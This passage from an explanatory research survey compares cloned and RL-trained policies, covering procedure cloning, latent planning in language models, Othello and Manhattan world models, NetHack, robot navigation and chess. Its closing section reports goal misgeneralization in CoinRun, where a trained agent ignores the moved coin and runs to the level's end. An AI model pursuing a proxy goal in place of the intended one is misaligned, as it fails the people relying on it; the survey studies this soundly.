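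1. Train a network to predict each map from the previous one.
2. In a new maze, feed the network its own output until the traced route reaches the agent's square.
3. Take the move written on that square.

In 32-by-32 mazes that neither network had trained on, the procedure clone succeeded every time and the plain clone never did. The plain clone had almost always succeeded in its training mazes, so it was large enough to represent a policy that worked there. Although its expert had planned every step, what the clone learned didn't carry over to other mazes. With at most 40 training mazes, training may have done little to favor a more general policy.

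Yang also had a clone predict the search maps as a side task, without using them to choose its move. This helped in smaller mazes but not in the large ones, so predicting the maps was not enough and the clone had to use them when choosing its move.

A procedure clone doesn't always search. In five simplified Atari games, the expert's search tree was too complicated to record, so Yang kept only the best sequence of moves it found. The clone learned to predict where that sequence ended and then to list its moves backward to the present. It therefore reproduced the result of a search without considering the alternatives the expert had rejected. Even so, it generalized better than plain clones when the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, and when the game was harder than in training.

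The method also helped when the expert was a script, in a task where two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The clone first predicted the script's target point and then chose its action. It scored 83.9 percent on the success measure, compared with 78.2 percent for the best earlier method.

Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama took the opposite approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, copies a network trained by RL into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action. As in DAgger, the tree acts and the network labels the states the tree reaches. VIPER gives more weight to states where the network's values for the best and worst actions are far apart, because mistakes there lose the most reward.

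The resulting tree contains no values and compares no outcomes, yet the researchers proved that their tree for a toy version of Pong never loses. So a policy can keep the full benefit of its teacher's comparisons without making any itself, as the lookup table for tic-tac-toe does.

### Language models and the words ahead

Language models begin by imitating people, who often know how a sentence will continue before they write it. Someone who writes "an accountant" must already have the noun in mind when choosing "an" over "a". A model that predicts such text well might therefore have to anticipate the noun too.

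In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to it. Being able to read the later word from the model's internal state in advance isn't enough.

Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were tested on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it. Only the largest model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a". In similar tests with "is" and "are", some models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the errors didn't always come from not knowing the answer.

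The models contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had got it right. Making them five times stronger where it had failed made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which models tend to choose anyway. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so the link between the noun and the article isn't just a direct word association.

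Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a representation of "rabbit" that shaped a whole line ending in that word. The Qwen models planned less. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so these models keep track of a rhyme but rarely plan the rest of the line around it.

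Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models store the coming rhyme. They studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

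Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly. At the best layer, it switched to the other poem's rhyme 63 percent of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B, hardly changed because they kept using the last word of the first line. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. As in Sokoban, a probe could find information about the future that the network didn't use.

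Hanna and Ameisen suggest that imitation creates little pressure to plan. During training, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the human-written "an" before its next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Planning lowers the loss only when a later word helps predict the current one. "Accountant" helps predict the "an" before it, but knowing a rhyme probably helps little in predicting most of the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen expect more planning from models trained by RL on their own output, because those models have to continue from what they have already written. The Qwen models they studied had been trained further after imitating text, so even the planning they found may not come from imitation alone.

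### Steps, shortcuts and horizons

A network may give the same answers as a procedure without carrying out the procedure's steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this with tasks such as adding a list of numbers when the total restarts from zero after reaching a maximum, as on a clock. They trained transformers to write out every intermediate total, then gradually removed these totals from the training examples until the networks gave the answer directly.

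For a given number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones. Deeper networks should have done better if the networks were still running through the same steps, one per layer. As the networks absorbed more steps, they also became less accurate on lists drawn from a different distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues explain that a transformer can learn a shortcut that computes the answer in parallel, and that such shortcuts can generalize worse than the written steps.

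The chess network has a similar constraint. With 15 layers, it can't visit hundreds of positions one after another as its expert does, so it has to replace most of the search with something faster. It still looks ahead along a few lines, but this look-ahead fades by about the seventh move. The network plans less far ahead than its expert, whereas Krueger was concerned about a clone that plans further ahead.

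A procedure clone could more easily search further than its expert, because the program around it can repeat a learned step indefinitely. Suppose an expert's maze search always gives up after five expansions, but every training maze has its exit within that distance. The recordings would show the search expanding many times but never giving up. In a larger maze, Yang's program would keep calling the network until the route was complete. If the learned step still worked there, the clone would find an exit that its expert could not.

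## Copying an expert that does not search

The chess networks copied a search program, and people writing text often know how a sentence will end, so the look-ahead in those clones may come from their experts. A cleaner test uses recordings from a source that never looks ahead. Researchers have trained networks on random games, random walks and the output of fixed rules, usually to find out whether a network that learns to predict a sequence also learns about the world that produced it.

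### Random games of Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next square. It had no built-in knowledge of the rules, the board or which squares are neighbors.

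As with any clone of a random player, training does not favor moves that win. But the clone has to predict which moves are legal, and that depends on the colors of discs that may have changed several times since a player placed them. So it has to track those changes, even though its expert never tries to win.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

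They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, while probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got about 25 percent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers edited its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the mistakes. The edited network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore uses its internal board to predict legal moves, even when that board is impossible.

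This is good evidence of a world model, but not of planning. The legal moves depend only on the current board, so looking ahead wouldn't lower the loss. Li and colleagues also measured which squares influenced each prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always only the squares that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if predicting skilled players' moves requires some of their strategy.

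Linear probes had failed because researchers labeled each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, and the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 percent. They also found that the board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, because in the second half of the game the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Simpler cues may be enough once most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it probably uses more than one method.

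The basic result has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Random walks through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared clones of a planner with a clone of a random walker. They reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated three kinds of route:

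- **Shortest paths** connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- **Noisy shortest paths** do the same after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks** start anywhere and take a random street at each of 3 to 100 steps.

Each recording gives the start and destination, then lists the turns as compass directions. All rows of the table except the first are in percent.

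| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in training | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Recognizes turns possible in one place but not another | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Completes a valid route | 99 | 96 | 99 |
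| Completes one when 10% of turns are random detours | 8 | 3 | 100 |

The fourth row comes from a strict test. The researchers chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and sampled 30 continuations of the first. The network passed only if, after the second route, it also gave every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 1 percent.

For pairs of places it hadn't trained on, the clone of the shortest-path planner took the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time. But it failed when a few detours forced it off those routes. The clone of the random walker still completed 74 percent of its routes when 75 percent of the turns were random detours.

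The random walks also provided the most data, which could explain part of the difference, but the variety of their routes is a more likely explanation. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the walker's clone and had ten times as many routes as the first network, yet it handled detours no better than the first. A detour from a random walk is also just another random step, so it doesn't take the clone far from its training data.

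The same was true in Othello. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games completed 97 percent of games legally, compared with 5 percent for the one trained on championship games. This comparison is less well controlled because the championship training set was more than a hundred times smaller.

Even the walker's clone produced routes that implied an inaccurate street map. When the researchers drew that map, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the clone's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

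### How a random walker's clone reaches a destination

A valid route has to end at the requested destination, so the walker's clone reached its destination 99 percent of the time, even though the walker had no destination. The clone could do this because the researchers put each walk's endpoint at the start of its recording, so the network learned which turns the walker took on walks that happened to end at a given place. A decision transformer similarly learns what an expert did before a given return.

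A small example shows how much this label changes. Suppose a walker on a line flips a coin at each step, has three steps left, and will end one square to the right. It must go right twice and left once, in one of three equally likely orders:

- right, right, left
- right, left, right
- left, right, right

Two of the three begin with a step to the right, so the best prediction for the next step is a 67 percent chance of going right, even though the coin is fair. If the walker has only one step remaining, the best prediction is a 100 percent chance of going right. To make these predictions, a network has to estimate where each step is likely to lead, which the walker never did.

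The clone also reached many destinations that random walks rarely reach. About 80 percent of its routes between randomly chosen places were valid, compared with 75 percent for the clone of the shortest-path planner. Its routes had about 60 percent more turns, which makes sense because random walks are seldom direct.

This clone pursues a goal fairly well by the behavioral tests described earlier. It changes course when the user changes the destination, and it recovers from detours. However, the user supplies the goal, and the tests don't show how the network chooses its turns. A rule like "head toward the destination" might account for much of its success.

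Random walks can also support planning if engineers add a planner. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of observations from random exploration, with no record of actions or rewards. The model learned how strongly the two observations are related at different distances in time. A planner then used these estimates to find routes through long mazes. As with the Trajectory Transformer, the program around the network did the planning.

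### Short rules that networks don't recover

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks like these learn easily after their initial training. They labeled every Othello board 0 or 1 at random and trained each network on a small set of examples. If a network organizes games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.71.

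When the researchers trained another kind of network to output the board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They conclude that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which editing the internal board changed the predictions, but it suggests that the internal board is less complete than it had seemed from the probes.

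They also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Here a fixed physical law generated the data, and the network predicted new orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to output the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fit its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law of gravity. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model given the true masses and positions.

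Many arguments about what a clone will learn assume that training favors the simplest process that fits the data. Newton's law can be written in one line, but the network trained to predict orbits seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts instead. The evidence is indirect, because further training tests what a network learns next, not how it made its original predictions. The network could also have predicted orbits from their shapes, as Kepler did, without representing forces. Still, the result makes it harder to predict a clone's internal computation from the simplicity of its expert, whether one expects the clone to plan or to copy the expert's rule.

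### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case of search-like computation, in a small network trained to find paths through trees. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes branching out from a root, with at most two branches at each node. The network received a shuffled list of the connections, the root, and a goal at the tip of a randomly chosen branch, and it learned to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of new ones.

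Finding the path forward from the root is hard because the right choice at each fork may depend on connections several steps away. Every node has only one parent, so the path is easy to trace backward from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that solving the forward problem therefore requires solving the backward one first.

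The network uses this shortcut. It has six layers and works as follows:

1. The first layer stores each connection as a pair, so that a node's parent can be found from the node.
2. The network copies the goal to the position where it will write its next step.
3. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node it has reached, climbing one level.
4. If the goal is more than five levels away, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces.
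5. If that isn't enough, it favors branches that don't end immediately.

To test the third step, the researchers replaced a layer's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the layer only finds that node, the replacement should make no difference. On paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well as before. Disrupting the pieces from the fourth step had little effect on these paths but a large effect on longer ones.

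Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network represents a goal and works through several steps before acting, but it never has to choose between alternatives while it climbs from the goal. The fourth and fifth steps come closer to search, since the network has to find pieces that connect and has to favor some branches over others. Unlike the Sokoban network, it hasn't been shown to extend competing routes and discard those that fail. It also receives its goal as part of each problem.

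### The expert's procedure and the work of predicting it

Brinkmann and colleagues point out that the method used to find the path doesn't affect the training data, because a tree has only one path between any two nodes. The program that writes the answers therefore doesn't have to search. It could grow each tree from the root, store the path to each new node, and read out the stored path as the answer. The clone sees only a shuffled list of connections, so it has to calculate the path. It can close this imitation gap because the missing information follows from what it sees.

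How an expert chooses its actions and how hard those actions are to predict are therefore separate questions:

| Expert | How it chooses | What an accurate clone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random Othello player | Picks any legal move | Work out the board |
| Random walker, endpoint hidden | Picks any street | Work out where it is |
| Random walker, endpoint given | Picks any street | Estimate where each turn leads |
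| Program with stored paths | Reads the next node | Trace the path from the goal |
| Minimax player of tic-tac-toe | Searches | Look up the move in a table |

It is reasonable to expect an accurate clone's behavior to be only as goal-directed as the expert's. However, the table also shows that the computation behind that behavior can be more or less elaborate than the expert's.

### Preparing for later predictions

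Even a network that only predicts the next item may compute things it needs later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, a network computes something because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones, so there is no trade-off between them.

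Pre-caching is possible because a transformer can read its own earlier activations. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j, and θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the total gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_{j\ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i adjust the computation at one position so that it helps with later ones. "Myopic" training removes the terms with j > i, which leaves only breadcrumbs. The resulting increase in loss measures how much pre-caching helps.

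Since the recording fixes the later items in advance, training favors preparing for the future without favoring any attempt to influence it.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated pre-caching on a stream of random numbers, a source that has no aim. The network usually had to repeat the current number x, but occasionally, when a signal appeared, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. That sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if the network has already calculated each sine when its number arrived. When the signal appeared only 1 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the sines were never needed. The network calculated them anyway, and its loss was 0.10, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always outputting zero.

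Ordinary text seems to require less preparation. Myopic training raised the loss of GPT-2, a small language model, only from 3.28 to 3.40, while preventing it from reading earlier activations raised the loss to 5.33. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that preparation also depends on the task. In networks trained on sequences from a formal grammar, the internal computation mostly concerned the next few items, while in path-finding tasks it also contained a lot of information about later steps.

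Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third mechanism, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because the feature helps at one position may also appear at positions where it has no use.

At any moment in an Othello game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues traced the training of an Othello network and found that the current prediction gave it no measurable push to represent those squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing did push it to represent them, but it still did so less accurately than for the squares that mattered for the next move, which helps explain why its representation of the board is incomplete.

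Rofin and colleagues found mixed results for language. Myopic training hurt very small language models trained on children's stories much more than it had hurt GPT-2, raising their loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the features most useful for predicting words up to five positions ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones. They consider the Gemma 2 result strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

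### When a clone of a simple rule could search

A clone of a simple rule could contain search if three conditions hold:

- The rule uses information that the clone doesn't see but can work out from what it does see.
- Comparing alternatives is a better way to work it out than memory or a shortcut.
- The network has enough layers, or enough steps of output, to make the comparison.

The random Othello player fails the second condition, because a clone can work out the board by following the moves in order. The tree network meets the first condition, but it avoids most of the comparisons by working up the tree from the goal.

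Changing the tree task so that the list of connections didn't show which node was the parent would remove that shortcut, because the path back from the goal would fork as well. The program could still read its answers from storage, but its clone would have to compute which branches lead to the root. It might explore routes and drop the ones that fail, like the Sokoban network. Or it might remove dead ends from their tips inward until only the path remained, which would solve the problem without comparing routes. Researchers would have to examine the network to tell which method it had learned.

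Recent theory suggests that a transformer could do the exploring. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a network with k layers that can search 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, which is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. It also proves that gradient-based training can learn this construction from suitable step-by-step examples. These examples spell out the steps of a search, as in procedure cloning, so the proof doesn't cover a clone trained only on the output of a simple rule.

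No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have found that a clone of a simple rule compares alternatives and chooses among them by an objective of its own. The tree network comes closest. The lack of such a finding is limited evidence that clones don't do this, because most of the experiments used tasks that don't require search or tested only what the network predicted. Researchers have looked for this even less in clones of robot scripts, although some scripts choose hidden waypoints that the clones have to infer.

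## Cloned and RL-trained policies on the same task

If it matters that an expert doesn't search, a policy cloned from a script should differ from one trained on the same task with reward. Several research groups have trained both kinds of policy on the same task, but the policies usually also differed in their training data and starting weights.

### Copying a rule-based NetHack bot

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from a randomly generated dungeon of more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface. Death ends the game for good. AutoAscend, the best-studied scripted expert for NetHack, won a 2021 contest between hand-written bots and trained networks. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes the bots' success partly to strategies like "Find Minetown", which programmers could easily write into them but networks struggled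 to discover from rare rewards.

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes AutoAscend as having eleven strategies, for tasks such as fighting, exploring and choosing safe food, and a controller that switches between them according to fixed conditions. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. Its overall strategy comes from rules, though it may calculate a route across a room.

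Piterbarg and colleagues recorded about 3 billion of the bot's steps and trained several networks on them. Some networks also learned to predict which strategy the bot was using. The researchers then trained the same designs on a mixture of the cloning loss and RL, giving each run 48 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives average game scores.

| Network | Cloning | Cloning and RL |
|---|---|---|
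| Recurrent network | 658 | 1,204 |
| Recurrent network with strategy labels | 931 | 1,551 |
| Recurrent network and transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Recurrent network and transformer, with strategy labels | 1,151 | 1,346 |

AutoAscend's average score was 8,556. The clones' scores were leveling off at about 1,000 as the number of recorded games approached 100,000, so more recordings alone would not have closed the gap.

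RL nearly doubled the plain recurrent network's score without taking it deeper into the dungeon. In the best runs, the average depth was 1.11 levels after cloning and 1.07 after adding RL, compared with 3.10 for the bot. The network trained with RL survived 63 percent more turns, so it seems to have gained its extra points by staying alive on the first level, although winning NetHack requires going deeper.

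In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) tested whether the clones had been too small and undertrained. They collected about 55 billion steps from AutoAscend and chose a network size to suit that much data. Their comparison uses only the human monk, a character AutoAscend plays unusually well.

| How the policy learned | Average score |
|---|---|
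| Best of three offline RL methods | 201 |
| Earlier mixture of RL and cloning | 2,809 |
| Large-scale cloning | 7,784 |
| Cloning, then RL with a penalty for departing from the clone | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend's recordings | 17,274 |

Offline RL learns from fixed recordings that include rewards. It did far worse than cloning here, so having rewards in the data isn't enough to make a better policy.

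The large clone reached 45 percent of the bot's score, and Tuyls and colleagues expect the gains from further scaling to level off well before the clone catches up. One likely reason is the imitation gap. AutoAscend tracks events from much earlier in the game, and the cloning loss kept falling as the researchers extended a network's input to as many as 4,096 past steps. Adding the character's inventory, which the bot uses but earlier clones often lacked, also lowered the loss. In Atari games, where the screen shows nearly everything that matters, clones of RL-trained networks reached their expert's score in seven of eight games without receiving any reward, then leveled off.

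### What RL erases

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that ordinary RL worsened a clone of AutoAscend that already played moderately well. Before RL, the clone scored just over 5,000 and rarely left the first level. RL therefore trained it mostly on that level, and the changes to its weights damaged what it had learned about deeper ones.

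The best remedy in NetHack was kickstarting, which adds a penalty to the RL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

The penalty grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the original clone's in the states the policy now reaches. λ sets the penalty's strength. With this penalty, RL raised the score to over 10,000.

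The improved policy also explored the dungeon more like AutoAscend did, so by that measure, adding a reward made the policy a better copy of the bot. Small errors had kept the clone from reaching the situations where the bot descends, and RL corrected some of those errors because they lowered the score.

RL could also remove useful behavior. NetHack contains a version of Sokoban that brings no immediate reward but leads to equipment that helps much later. Wołczyk and colleagues tested policies by starting them at the point where AutoAscend had first entered a level. Policies trained with plain RL lost the ability to handle the Sokoban level, because other behavior earned points sooner. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, since the policy didn't reach Sokoban early in training. Another method preserved it by continuing to train the policy to match the clone's actions in states from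 the bot's recordings.

So training on reward doesn't automatically favor behavior that increases reward over a long horizon. In this case the long-horizon behavior came from a script, and the policy kept it during RL only when training included a cloning loss.

### Language models playing NetHack

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. They trained two language models to play NetHack by choosing among 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring or fighting. For imitation, they recorded 1,024 games played by a larger language model rather than a script. For RL, the reward was the change in the game score. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same skills.

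| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 216 |
| Imitation | 542 | 626 |
| RL | 550 | 675 |
| Imitation, then RL | 831 | 1,016 |

Imitation and RL led to similar scores, with differences within the margin of error. Using both worked better than either alone, although RL added fewer points to the models that had already learned by imitation. The type of action available to the models mattered more than the training method. When the models had to select individual game commands instead of skills, RL brought them to only 203 and 335 points.

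Models trained by the two methods could score equally and still have learned different things. Cupiał and colleagues measured how well the models played, and a model that explores well could earn as many points as one that fights well.

These trained policies are far from winning NetHack, but other systems have come closer, and one has won. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that happened in their games. It scored each run by how often human players who reach the same depth and experience level go on to win. By July 2026, the best single run had reached 25.7 percent, and an agent that could learn from earlier attempts at the same dungeon had reached 40.8 percent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, on its third attempt. The model wrote its own software for playing, including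 code for the tedious parts.

Rule-based bots had won before. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, use software that searches possible courses of the game to find a winning path for nearly 80 percent of starting seeds within five minutes. These wins don't show whether cloning or RL is more likely to produce a planner, because Astra's training combined both, and Ryan, Khan and Wilson's software searches because people built it to.

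### Finding objects in a house

Household navigation allows a comparison between experts. In a common task, a simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar house and has to find an object such as a chair, using its camera. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, cloned three kinds of demonstration and then trained the clones with RL:

- People searched for the object.
- A planner with a full map took the shortest path to it.
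- A program explored by repeatedly heading for the edge of the area it had seen.

The third expert is closest to a script, since it follows a general rule for exploring.

RL worked best on policies cloned from people rather than from automatic experts. This was true even among clones that had been equally successful on the training houses before RL, and even on test episodes where the clones of the automatic experts had started with an advantage. A clone's score before RL therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will do afterward. Its habits also matter, because they determine which situations it reaches and which of its attempts earn a reward.

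The shortest-path planner is given the object's location, which its clone lacks, so the clone faces the imitation gap. The exploration program searches, but without the knowledge of houses that leads a person to look for a bed down the hall. RL can strengthen such search habits only if the policy already shows them sometimes.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also found that RL added less as the number of human demonstrations grew and the clones improved. Their best policy succeeded in 65 percent of test episodes, and they could reach 90 percent of that performance with fewer than half the demonstrations.

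Enough shortest-path demonstrations can still produce a capable robot. SPOC, a transformer from 2023, learned to navigate and handle objects by imitating such paths in simulated houses. On one object-finding benchmark, it succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent for PoliFormer, which learned the same task by RL in 2024. The two systems also differ in their networks and amount of training experience, so the training method may explain only part of the gap.

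### Changing the rules after training

The navigation results concern new houses with the same goal, but Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the task itself in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a form of cloning that trains a language model on example answers. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

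| Accuracy under the new rules | Before | After cloning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

All the models received the new rules in their instructions. The clones seem to have stopped using that part of the instructions, much as a robot in an earlier section carried out the scene's usual task whatever the instruction was. The clones could minimize the cloning loss without using the rules, because the rules never changed during training. But the rules were also constant during RL, so that can't be the whole explanation. RL samples the model's own answers and reinforces the ones that work, which may disturb its existing abilities less than training it to reproduce someone else's.

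*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that much of the failure came from the training examples. In its experiments on the card game and a text version of Sokoban, clones learned to follow new instructions when the instructions varied during training. When the example answers also included the reasoning, clones did better on harder problems, such as larger Sokoban boards. With both changes, they matched or outperformed the RL-trained models.

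This reply weakens the claim that cloning necessarily produces memorization. It also fits earlier results on procedure cloning, where recording the steps of a search helped networks in new mazes. But it doesn't show that an ordinary recording of a script would have the same effect. A script's actions usually come without reasoning, and its programmer may never have varied the instructions.

Robot experiments have found a similar difference. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. RL was better at handling unfamiliar objects and instructions, and at recovering when the arm or the object was out of place. It had little advantage when only the visual appearance of the scene changed. This pattern makes sense if practice mainly helps the robot deal with the consequences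 of its own movements. An RL policy makes many failed grasps during training, which are rare in the successful demonstrations used to train a clone.

RL can also find a method the expert never used. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), one task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot picked up the can, carried it over and put it down. After RL with a reward only for finishing the task, the robot sometimes pushed the can into place instead. The reward must have reinforced pushing, since no demonstration showed it.

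The clone still made the discovery possible. With one demonstration per task, RL raised success on a set of long tasks from about 17 to 92 percent. When the starting model never succeeded, RL had no successes to reinforce and the robot learned nothing. A robot can discover pushing without planning it, because a failed grasp may accidentally knock the can toward the pot, and RL then makes that movement more frequent.

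### A chess clone before and after RL

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) compare a chess network before and after reinforcement learning. They took the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues had examined and trained it for 2,000 steps on games against itself. The network chose its moves without search, and the reward depended on the game's result. A penalty discouraged it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly.

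The best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.7 percent on 100,000 puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on forced checkmates in four moves. Miłosz and colleagues caution that they tried many settings, so some of the best version's lead may be due to luck.

RL mostly promoted moves that the clone already ranked near the top. In 71 percent of the puzzles that the clone failed, the correct move was its second choice. RL recovered none of the solutions to which the clone had given less than about 5 percent probability. Sandmann and colleagues had found that an earlier Leela network rejected correct solutions in favor of safer moves. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that RL corrects this tendency, but their puzzle results show only that the ranking of moves changed.

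Another version learned directly from puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 percent of the puzzles, more than any version trained with RL, but lost 258 rating points and scored only 22 percent against the original. Puzzles are designed to have a winning move and most positions don't have one, so a network trained on puzzles will presumably play unsound attacks. Looking ahead should help with both puzzles and games, yet this network improved only at puzzles, so a rise in puzzle accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned to plan in general.

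After plain RL with no penalty, the network's chance of playing out a complete five-move checkmate when sampling its moves fell to 7 percent of the original network's. It had concentrated on a narrow range of play. As in NetHack, the clone supplied behavior that short-run reward would not have preserved.

RL moved the robot policy further from its starting point than the chess policy. The chess network had copied an expert much stronger than itself, and its RL training was brief and kept it close to the clone, so there was little to gain except by reordering its best moves. The robot's task was simple and had several solutions, so RL could find a new one by chance. In both cases, the behaviors RL could select depended on what the clone sometimes did.

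### When RL misses its own goal

A policy trained on reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid monsters and jump over pits, but it used those skills to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

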